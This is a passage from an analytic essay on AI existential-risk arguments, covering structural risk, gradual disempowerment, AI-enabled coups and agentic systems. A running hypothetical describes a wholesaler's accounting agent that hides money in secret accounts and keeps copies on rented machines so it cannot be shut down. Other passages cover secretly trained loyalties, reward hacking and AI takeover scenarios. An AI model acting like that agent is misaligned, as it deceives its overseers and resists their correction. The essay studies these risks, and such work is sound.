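Cybersecurity appears in the diagram only as an influence on relations between states. The evidence for the early steps is often solid, because researchers have documented surveillance and disinformation at length. The later steps are more speculative. For instance, false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a further argument is needed to show that similar claims could turn a future pandemic into an existential catastrophe.

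Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve the most attention, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they identify, while relations between states and citizens affect only the risk of a repressive regime. It is hard to see how they reach five, since the arrows they describe run directly from state relations to only three of these sources (nuclear weapons, biological weapons and unaligned AGI). State relations presumably affect the other two through a general factor, the diversion of money and attention to the arms race. Counting arrows also does not measure danger, since one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this, call such deductions "speculative at best" and suggest adding numerical estimates in future work.

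The paper's argument covers six dangers, and it discusses loss of control of unaligned AGI in one short paragraph, giving it less space than social media. According to that paragraph, states or companies in an arms race may cut corners on safety to make their systems more capable, and the result could be catastrophic if they are still doing so when someone builds an AGI. The paragraph does not explain why a carelessly built AGI would be dangerous. The literature review provides some of that explanation, mentioning the difficulty of aligning advanced AI with human values, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, and Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century.

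This is embedding, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are open about their purpose and affiliations. They want to "bridge the gap" between research on AI's present harms and research on existential risk, and they say they do not deny the danger from more advanced systems. Benjamin Bucknall did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and AI Safety Support helped introduce the two authors. Shiri Dori-Hacohen belongs to a university laboratory on threats to the information ecosystem, one of the paper's two main themes. They also thank reviewers from SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety, so they did not present this argument only to an ethics audience. Nothing in the paper suggests that it began as an argument about rogue AI.

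### Losing control to machines, to institutions or to nobody

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that current AI mostly worsens existing dangers. Other writers think an AI catastrophe would come mainly from structural causes, but they disagree about who or what would end up in control.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, and the automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs no human workers. The web supplies people with cheap goods, so regulators struggle to prove any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut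 down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Andrew Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert one member.

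In this story, people lose control to AI. The companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" produced by training, which is close to Carlsmith's account of how a system gets the wrong goal. Critch therefore wants AI systems that strongly prefer not to push humans aside and markets with less pressure to automate, and he thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

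In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of 3,555 papers, contrasts "decisive" risk with "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes over. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's hypothetical example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and countries that no longer trust each other go to war.

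In this scenario, the organisations that exercise control break down, and no machine or institution takes over from them. An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from the worst of it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

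*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea more systematically. Bales sets aside the most dramatic possibilities by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. He claims that AI will still cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that together these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. He also claims that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe.

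Bales's argument depends mainly on the claim that harms interact. His main reason for this claim is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest, and it also lets rich people buy protection from problems they might otherwise try to solve. Repeated emergencies exhaust hospitals and governments. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Bales recognises that interactions could also help, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation, but he concentrates on the bad ones because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. His conclusion is therefore modest, and he compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which does not require showing that it probably will.

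Bales's model has three possible endings. In one, a few people, companies or states gain lasting power over everyone else, so most people lose control to institutions. In another, competition leads powerful groups to delegate nearly every decision to AI, and the interactions between these systems shape the world without human direction. In the third, AI deliberately takes over. Bales admits that this may look implausible in a society like today's, but argues that AI could seize power much more easily in a society that has already delegated most of it and can barely coordinate. A less capable system could succeed there, and a less power-hungry one might think it worth trying.

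*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. David Krueger, who criticized the terms "accident" and "misuse", is one of its six authors. In the paper's view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people can vote and boycott, but mostly because these systems have always needed people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to sell what people want, and people can pay because employers need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

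If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it, and the pressure to serve them disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil and have less need to listen to their citizens. Attempts to fix this may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

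In this model, people lose control mainly to institutions that run on AI, and each system may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that people will gradually cede the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. This personal judgement is far higher than Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI, so Critch, at least, is not using structural risk as a tactful substitute for a risk he fears more.

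### If the pressure were gone

To apply the removal test here, we imagine institutions that reward caution and put nobody under pressure to automate. The wholesaler's firm was already close to this, since no competitor was hurrying it. Structure did make matters worse in one way, because payroll and loans had come to depend on the agent. Without that dependence, the finance director could have cut the agent off with much less disruption, but the agent would still have hidden the money and its copies would still have been running on rented machines.

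The test can also run in reverse, by removing every misaligned goal and checking whether the danger remains. Suppose that the agent is perfectly obedient and that every wholesaler in the country has one like it. Each firm lets its agent buy, sell and set prices, because a firm that waits for human approval loses the deal. After ten years nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. Any director can switch off her own agent without resistance, but her firm would be bankrupt within a month. If the market as a whole begins to treat customers badly, no director can change it, even though no agent has a misaligned goal.

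Loss of control, as Carlsmith describes it, and gradual disempowerment can therefore each happen without the other. The obedient agents meet only half of the definition of loss of control, because people can no longer correct the overall result but no system is pursuing a goal its owner did not intend. Carlsmith also leaves out power that people hand over voluntarily, so his estimate would not cover this case.

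Structural accounts all keep Possibility in some form, and most strengthen Incentives. They differ over the later premises:

| Account | Does AI need unintended goals? | Does AI seek power? | Do people permanently lose power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk factor | Only for one of the six risks | The argument does not say | Possibly, by several routes |
| Production web | Yes | In effect, since companies expand and defend themselves | Yes |
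| Accumulative risk | No | No | Yes, through collapse |
| Polycrisis | No | In one of three endings | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Yes |

The remedies differ in the same way. Taxing AI revenue or requiring human approval for important decisions would slow the handover of power and so limit what a misaligned system could do, but neither would reveal a hidden goal. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it.

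### Dilution or a better description

One reader of Critch's post called it a distraction because the biggest problems do involve agency. This is the case for seeing structural risk as a diluted version of the original argument. Someone who learned about AI catastrophe only from the AIES paper would know a good deal about surveillance and arms races, but almost nothing about why a system might resist correction. A funder who accepted that account could spend everything on diplomacy and media literacy. An author need not intend to mislead for this to happen, since covering six risks in eleven pages leaves little room for each.

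Another reader praised the same post for showing that an AI catastrophe "doesn't require an agent to take over the whole world". On this reading, structural accounts describe more accurately how people would lose control. Anyone telling the familiar takeover story has to explain how a machine in a laboratory could defeat everyone else. Structural writers have less to explain, because in their accounts people connect AI to banks, armies and power grids for ordinary commercial reasons, and disconnecting it would then do too much damage. Carlsmith himself allows for a system that turns against a society already dependent on it. Bales's account of takeover describes how a society might reach that state.

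The better-description reading works well for Critch and for Bales's takeover ending, because both still include AI systems that pursue goals people did not choose. It works less well for Kasirzadeh's collapse, which is a different catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment is also different but closely related, and a society that had given up most of its influence would struggle to notice or stop a rogue system. The AIES paper does dilute the argument for loss of control, but its stated subject was the risk from weaker systems, and it would be unfair to criticise it for addressing that subject.

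A paper at an ethics conference can address both corporate power and superintelligence. In 2021 AIES published Leggett's *Feeding the Beast*, with a subtitle that names superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Leggett describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose" and can already act against human welfare when the law is weak. The comparison explains a misaligned goal in terms that critics of corporate power will recognise.

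### Can anything count against it?

Nearly every harm has some structural cause, so a sceptic may doubt that any evidence could show structural risk to be small. Some of the accounts are open to this objection. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask a loss of human influence, so good economic news does not count against their warning. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* maintains that companies can drift towards disaster while completing every safety process. If so, a clean safety record offers little reassurance.

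Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or changed how they were used. He expects protest, political conflict and differences between countries to divert or reverse the trends, perhaps violently and perhaps before advanced AI arrives. A reader of Critch's post made a similar but narrower argument that companies will not always automate as soon as it is profitable, because large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel.

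Jedlička is right that the scenarios give opponents too little to do, but he somewhat overstates the case. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail, including better surveillance and the growing political influence of AI companies. Those reasons might be wrong, but they can be examined, as can the comparison with oil states. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens for revenue.

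Kasirzadeh answers the charge of excessive complexity by arguing that if society is a web of connected systems, a simple model will miss dangers that a complicated one can capture. She recommends monitoring those systems for warning signs and testing the hypothesis in simulations. Other researchers have tried to make the category more precise. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risk into structural causes, system causes and harmful feedback loops, and proposes mapping and simulating them. Chin reduces one version of gradual loss of control to a short sequence in which each step could turn out to be false: capable AI spreads, replaces paid workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need.

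The most useful reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, how much popular culture people still create, and whether democratic pressure still changes policy. If AI took over most work while households kept their spending power and policy still followed what voters wanted, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question what level of any measure would signal danger, and Kasirzadeh leaves such thresholds to other research. Until somebody sets them in advance, supporters will be able to explain away almost any result.

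The original argument has a similar weakness, since a system that behaves well might be safe or might be waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Researchers can at least experiment on individual models by changing their training and observing the results. They can't rerun an economy in the same way, so structural theorists have even more reason to state their predictions early.

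## Concentration of power: who controls the AI

In accounts of concentrated power, a few people, firms or states use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone choosing it or gaining from it. Concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on a forecast that AI will go rogue, and it is shared by people who have little interest in that possibility. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of a panel on European AI governance, 55% named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, ahead of disinformation (46%) and algorithmic discrimination (41%). Several panellists said they were more concerned about the near and medium term than about existential risk. Anyone who wants to interest such readers in an AI catastrophe therefore has an obvious reason to write about power.

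Definitions of power concentration vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power in the same category as the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so growing inequality is enough to count. Lasting control over other people is a much stronger condition, and even that may fall short of catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who claims that concentrated power leads to permanent disempowerment must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

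### Two questions in one word

A worry about "power over AI" may be about whether anyone can direct and stop the systems, or about who can. To see how the answers to these two questions combine, suppose the wholesaler's accounting agent has grown into software that handles payments for a whole country.

| | A few people hold it | Many people hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can correct it** | The government runs the only copy. The agent obeys, so the president has it freeze the opposition's accounts. | Every firm, union and household has an obedient copy. Some owners use theirs to launder money. |
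| **People cannot correct it** | One bank runs the only copy. The agent builds secret reserves, and the bank's staff cannot shut it down. | Thousands of firms download the agent. Every copy builds secret reserves, and shutting one down leaves the rest running. |

Papers about concentrated power usually describe the case where the president controls the AI. Carlsmith's argument is about the bank and the thousands of firms, and applies to both in much the same way. The household copies are the most attractive case, but they still allow misuse and could also lead to gradual disempowerment.

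From outside, the bank's case may look much like the government's. Citizens would see one institution growing rich and influential, and they would naturally blame its directors, who might believe they were in charge. A case can also change without anyone noticing. For example, the president may rely on an obedient agent for two years and discover in the third that it has stopped obeying.

### Who chooses the objective?

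Ethics researchers were writing about power well before the recent arguments over superintelligence. Much of their research is about whether an algorithm treats equally deserving people from different groups alike. Kasy and Abebe object in their FAccT paper *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) that "deserving" usually means whatever the algorithm's owner cares about.

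Suppose an employer wants productive workers, and each applicant is either productive or not. One popular standard, predictive parity, requires that the people hired from each group be equally productive on average. An employer automatically meets this standard if it can predict productivity perfectly and hires everyone worth the wage. The standard doesn't cover whether profit should decide who gets a job.

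Better prediction can make things worse. Suppose an employer cannot tell which applicants are productive and hires them all, because the average worker in each group is worth the wage. It then buys software that identifies the unproductive applicants, and it stops hiring them. Hiring is now fairer by the standard of predictive parity, since everyone hired from either group is productive, but some people have lost their income.

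Kasy and Abebe found a similar tension in data from Compas, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They estimated that if its scores were perfectly accurate, the gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants would stay at about 23 days, while the interquartile range, the spread across the middle half of all defendants, would grow from 25 days to 60. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that the scores are as good as random among defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

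Kasy and Abebe instead ask who gets to choose the algorithm's objective. They also infer from decisions how much weight each person's benefit receives, and treat these weights as one measure of people's effective social power. If helping someone costs *c* and brings that person an expected benefit of *b*, a decision-maker who weighs costs against benefits will help only if the person's weight is at least *c*/*b*. Suppose a programme costs $1,000 per person and would be worth $500 to Ann and $2,000 to Ben. If the programme accepts Ann and rejects Ben, Ann's weight must be at least 2 and Ben's at most 0.5, so a dollar of benefit to Ann counts at least four times as much as a dollar of benefit to Ben.

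The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade (2021) describe a class with this kind of power, the "coding elite", which has technical control over the digital means of production and extracts labour from a marginalised or unpaid "cybertariat". Chan and colleagues have since raised the issue of power in a FAccT paper on increasingly agentic systems.

Asking who chooses the objective assumes that the system will then pursue it. Under Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty premise, getting the system to do so may be the hard part. The wholesaler's directors owned the data, chose the agent and set its goal, which is all the power that Kasy and Abebe ask about, but the agent still hid money from them. The weights an auditor would infer from the agent's decisions might not match the interests of anyone at the firm.

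Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether researchers could place today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. Doing so might well help the two fields work together. But it could obscure the difference between directors who use an agent to dominate a country and directors who cannot switch their agent off.

### How a few people could seize a country

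Safety researchers describe a more sudden and more military form of concentrated power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends their work.

Arguments about AI and concentration of power start from the fact that rulers need other people's cooperation. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process arrests, and engineers to keep the power stations running. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. A leader whose AI systems can do these jobs no longer has to persuade people to do them.

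The second concern is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps to build a system could secretly train it to serve them, as in the earlier case of the engineer at an AI company. If an army then adopted the system, it would still secretly serve that person. A president may not need secrecy, because he can openly order the army to buy systems that obey him, but a company executive has no such authority and would depend on it.

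A few people may also gain access to capabilities that nobody else has. If only one group can use the best systems for planning and hacking, its opponents may not know what to defend against.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies three groups who might seize an automated military: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build it, and leaders already in office. Enemies would find cyber-attacks especially tempting because a successful hacker could take command of the army, whereas bombing would only weaken it.

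The economic route is slower. If two countries both double their output every year and one is a year ahead, it will always be twice as rich. Now suppose that growth speeds up, so that each economy doubles in its first year, triples in its second and quadruples in its third. The country that is a year ahead starts out twice as rich as its rival, is three times as rich a year later, and then four times, purely because it started earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the leader could then make its advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

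That conclusion depends on growth continuing to accelerate and on the laggard failing to copy the leader. Arbel and Tokson's point about how fast AI knowledge leaks counts against the second condition. The coup scenario depends less on growth, but it requires AI that can replace a large share of a country's soldiers and officials. Both scenarios are forecasts, so a paper about either could run into FAccT's rule on "purely hypothetical concerns" as easily as a paper about rogue AI. A paper on power concentration is easier to publish when it starts with companies that already exist.

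### Spreading control and perfecting it

The removal test works in both directions here. If power were not concentrated, so that no person, company or state had much more AI than any other, the wholesaler's agent would still hide its accounts. The firm was an ordinary business with no special influence, and its trouble came from the goal it had given the agent.

Spreading control could increase the danger. Suppose that each organisation with an advanced system has a 1% chance of losing control of it in a way that nobody can contain, and that these failures are independent. The total risk is then 1% with one such organisation and about 63% with 100. These figures are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that nobody can contain a failure. If the other 99 organisations could use their systems to stop the one that went wrong, wide ownership might be much safer than a single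 project with nobody outside to help.

Conversely, if every technical fault were removed and each system did exactly what its operator intended, loss of control would disappear, but the president could still freeze his opponents' accounts. He might even find it easier, because an official could refuse and the agent would not. Progress on alignment, in the narrow sense of doing what the operator wants, could therefore make tyranny more stable.

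One response is to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. This is compatible with keeping AI correctable, since a system that can refuse some orders need not refuse to be shut down. It could decline a task and still let people inspect, retrain or stop it, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without mutinying. But a determined president would then order his engineers to retrain it. Whether the refusal survives depends on the institutions that decide who may retrain the system.

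An account based on concentration of power keeps the premises Possibility and Incentives. It drops Alignment Difficulty, because a tyrant needs AI systems that do what he wants. It changes Power-Seeking so that a person rather than the AI seeks power, and Disempowerment so that a few people remain in charge. It can also keep Catastrophe, at least for those who agree with Ord that a permanent dictatorship would be one.

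The two dangers may still be linked in practice. Someone planning a coup with AI has to give the systems real force and cannot let many people check them, because those people might refuse to help or reveal the plan. A misaligned system could also most easily take power for itself under these conditions. A paper about coups that explained this could keep most of the original argument. Without that explanation, readers would conclude that the problem is the would-be dictator and that the same AI would be safe in better hands.

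Some people who want ethics and safety researchers to cooperate reject this exercise. They argue that a few unaccountable companies are the source of both present and future harms, so it hardly matters whether AI is stupid or superintelligent. This argument makes sense as a basis for a political campaign, because both groups of researchers could support slowing those companies down. It is less helpful to a public agency that has taken over a company's model and needs to know whether the model will resist being shut down.

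### When remedies conflict

Merging AI projects is attractive to anyone worried about races because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually means less corner-cutting. A single project also has fewer computers to guard and fewer customers to vet, making misuse easier to prevent. But whoever runs it would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and no competitor could expose or resist an abuse.

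Keeping a dangerous model private raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that staff were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. Withholding a model looks responsible to someone worried about misuse, because criminals cannot buy access to it. But the company still has the model, which may alarm someone worried about coups.

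Publishing a model's weights spreads power over the model more widely. Anyone with suitable computers can run, study and adapt it, and no company can withdraw it or raise its price. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, and users can remove the safeguards. The effect on the risk of losing control of AI is mixed. Outside researchers can look for bad goals in the model that the developer missed, but if they find one, nobody can shut down every copy centrally.

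Open release may also spread power less than its supporters hope. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) questions whether making privately held information public reduces concentration. Those with the most computing power can do the most with public information, and the paper predicts that they will gain nearly exclusive control over AI models. It proposes that the people who supply information bargain over it collectively.

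Of the 15 themes in the 163 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, only the balance between openness and security differed significantly in frequency between modes of engagement. Its frequency did not differ significantly between ethics and safety papers. Many of the papers that combine the two fields' concerns treat openness as a matter of misuse and staged release. Some of the "critical bridging" papers also address who controls AI and who can afford it. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, think open weights are probably essential to protect against a company changing its strategy, while Varshney warns that open access may be "colonial" if it costs too much to use.

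Across the full set of 3,555 papers, safety researchers study open-weight models mainly as a route to misuse, while ethics researchers are more interested in liability and accountability. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that the risks of a release depend partly on whether one fears malicious use or concentrated power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the central disagreement is over how much centralised control is justified, and they say technical answers are still missing.

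Those answers would probably depend on the model. A small model that translates documents can do little harm in anyone's hands, so there is a strong case for publishing it. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous in the hands of criminals or a single company, and neither full release nor full secrecy addresses both dangers.

### Audits and divided authority

Outside audits are the best candidate for addressing both concerns, because the same search can find unintended goals and deliberately hidden loyalties in an AI. Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators permanent access would help with both, provided the company cannot choose friendly evaluators or dismiss inconvenient ones.

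The two fields have developed different parts of this remedy. Ethics researchers have produced many auditing methods, including ways to detect bias and standard documents that describe datasets and models. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in the bridging group discussed the knowledge and legal authority that public oversight needs, compared with 13 of the 38 safety papers. The numbers are small, but they suggest an opening at FAccT for a safety researcher who wants to write about catastrophe while staying on the subject of public oversight.

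The audit that Kasy and Abebe recommend shows why both pieces are necessary. The auditor first chooses an outcome, such as income or jail time, a population, and a measure of inequality or welfare. The auditor then calculates how each person's outcome affects that measure, estimates how the algorithm's decisions change it, and compares the algorithm with an alternative. Such an audit could show that the wholesaler's agent was hurting small suppliers, but it would not reveal a secret account until somebody went unpaid. An inspection of the agent's training and records might find the account earlier but miss the harm to suppliers.

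Limits on any one actor's control can also serve both purposes. A developer could require several people from different departments to approve any change to a model's goals or grant of new powers. That would make it harder for an executive to install a private loyalty, and harder for a misaligned system to get what it wants by deceiving one person. If the wholesaler had required two signatures to open a bank account, and the banks had enforced the rule, the agent could not have built up its hidden reserves alone. Stopping a system should be easier than expanding its powers. Requiring two signatures to suspend the agent as well would have slowed the finance director when she needed to act. Letting one person suspend a system invites sabotage, but a mistaken suspension is usually much easier to reverse than a mistaken grant of power.

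Neither measure helps much against a government that controls the auditors and appoints all the signatories. Independent courts and a free press matter more in that case, but they don't correct a faulty goal in the AI itself.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 leading AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to advanced AI, and the debate mixed the two meanings of "power". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman also called curing cancer in exchange for all human control "a terrible sales pitch".

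On 25 November Axios reported that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue by analogy with self-driving cars that it makes sense for people to drive less once the evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks it is good.

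The evidence about Anthropic's staff came from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot judge how widespread the view is. Amodei's views came from his public remarks, such as a February interview in which he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills also reported him saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

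Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its article.

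The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but one of Amodei's examples falls between the two. In a 2024 essay he described, without recommending it, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from humans. Deciding who gets what is much closer to governing than driving a car is, and Kasy and Abebe would ask who set the weights.

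In the remarks quoted, Wang and Altman opposed giving control to AI but did not say which people should keep it. A company whose AI obeyed its chief executive perfectly would meet Wang's demand, and so would the president with the payment system. Amodei was more specific, saying he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* also quotes him as opposing any seizure of power by laboratories, including a laboratory "usurping power and giving it to AI itself".

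That last possibility combines both dangers, because a few people would make the decision and nobody could reverse it afterwards. It is also hard to classify under Carlsmith's definition, which excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. The laboratory would be acting voluntarily, but everyone else would lose control without being asked.

The executives said much less about how people would remain able to correct their systems. Amodei accepted that recursive self-improvement may need limits, and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. He did not say where the limit should be. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament could then keep every legal power over the country's payment system but be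 unable to tell whether the agent was following its orders.

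## Growing agency: loss of control in the vocabulary of fairness research

Papers on misuse, races and concentrated power are mostly about people and contain little about what an AI system might be trying to do. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, FAccT 2023) returns the focus to the system's behaviour. It keeps more of Carlsmith's argument than the AIES papers on races and risk factors do, and presents it largely in terms that fairness researchers already used.

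### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues draw no line between agents and tools. They list four characteristics, each a matter of degree, that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if its developers had built it to achieve one measurable objective.
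- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on each other over time, or its predictions reach into the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, follow the links, read the papers, look through bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic to search the internet and compile the review itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT could already do to some extent. This would save the user the work of choosing relevant papers, but it would also take away their control over that choice.

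The example shows underspecification most clearly, because the user specifies a topic but not a method. The system also searches without a person approving each step, and it decides what to look for next based on what it has found. Goal-directedness is harder to see from outside. If the developers had trained the system to please readers who liked long bibliographies, it might pad its reviews with irrelevant papers, and a user who had not read those papers would not notice.

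Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent, because its actions affect only the product it is making. They also set aside the question of consciousness. Their model is closer to the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which one party delegates a task to another with different incentives and information.

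The wholesaler's agent has all four marks. The firm told it to build up cash without explaining how, let it move money directly, scored it on one number and gave it five years. Weakening any one of them would have helped. A fixed list of approved banks would have ruled out the secret accounts. If staff had approved every transfer, whatever its size, the agent would have gained nothing by splitting them. If the firm had scored each week's work separately, renting machines to guard against some future outage would not have been worth the cost. But each change would have made the agent slower or less useful, so a firm would be reluctant to make it.

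Agency therefore does better on the removal test than the other named causes. The agent would still have hidden the money even if there were no criminals, competitors or powerful owners, but software that only recommended transfers to staff could not have opened an account. The result is not entirely clear-cut, because agency may not have been a deliberate choice. Chan and colleagues warn that it can emerge from general improvements in capability. Even a program that only predicts what people will like may learn to change their interests instead of improving its predictions.

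### How the six premises reappear

| Premise | Counterpart in the 2023 paper | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Scaling up existing methods will probably produce noticeably more agentic systems | Most of it, without the claim that they will outperform the best humans |
| Incentives | Profit, military advantage and scientific prestige, with few regulations in the way | All of it |
| Alignment Difficulty | Objectives are hard to specify, systems can learn the wrong goal, and reward hacking is common | Most of it |
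| Power-Seeking | "Instrumental goals", such as gaining wealth and avoiding being switched off | An uncertain possibility |
| Disempowerment | "Collective disempowerment", as people cede decisions to AI | The loss of power, but not its permanence |
| Catastrophe | None | Nothing |

Reward hacking means exploiting a reward signal in a way the designers did not foresee. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with the boat-racing agent that Hendrycks and colleagues also use, and cite research in which larger models or longer training suddenly made the problem worse. A more capable system is better at finding loopholes. Chan and colleagues add that designers may know about the danger and deploy a system anyway if other people will bear the harm.

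The paper presents the argument about resources and correction under instrumental goals. Its evidence is a 2022 study in which more reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Apparently nobody had asked for these goals. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

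Both topics come at the end of the discussion of harms, under the heading "Harms Yet To Be Identified". The heading refers to harms nobody has thought of that such behaviour could lead to, but it is an odd label for two topics the paper does identify. A hurried reader could easily mistake the most distinctive part of the loss-of-control argument for a list of leftover points.

Collective disempowerment gets more prominence. A society might decide to let an AI system set its taxes, or separate groups might delegate one task after another until people had little left to decide. Chan and colleagues expect that people would then struggle to control the systems, partly because it is hard to give them the right objectives. People would also struggle to understand the systems, because examining a single decision may not reveal the long-term plan behind it.

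In this account people mostly hand power to the systems, while in Carlsmith's the systems take it. Chan and colleagues never connect the two accounts by explaining that a system with instrumental goals might refuse to give back the power people had ceded. All the parts of that argument are in the paper, a page or so apart, and a reader who already knew the argument would put them together, but other readers might not.

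A text search finds neither "existential" nor "extinction" in the body of the paper. "Existential" appears only in one author's affiliation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and in the title of a cited work, *Democratising Risk: In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*. Chan and colleagues cite that work when they mention accusations against "some who study the harms of more agentic systems". Judging by the cited work's title, these are presumably people who study existential risk, but readers would have to check the reference to learn that.

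### Writing for fairness researchers

Chan and colleagues start from fairness researchers' existing call to anticipate the harms of algorithms instead of only reacting to them. They describe their work as continuing research on automated decision-making in courts, hospitals and public services. In their view, that research had focused on other systems simply because few agents were in public use.

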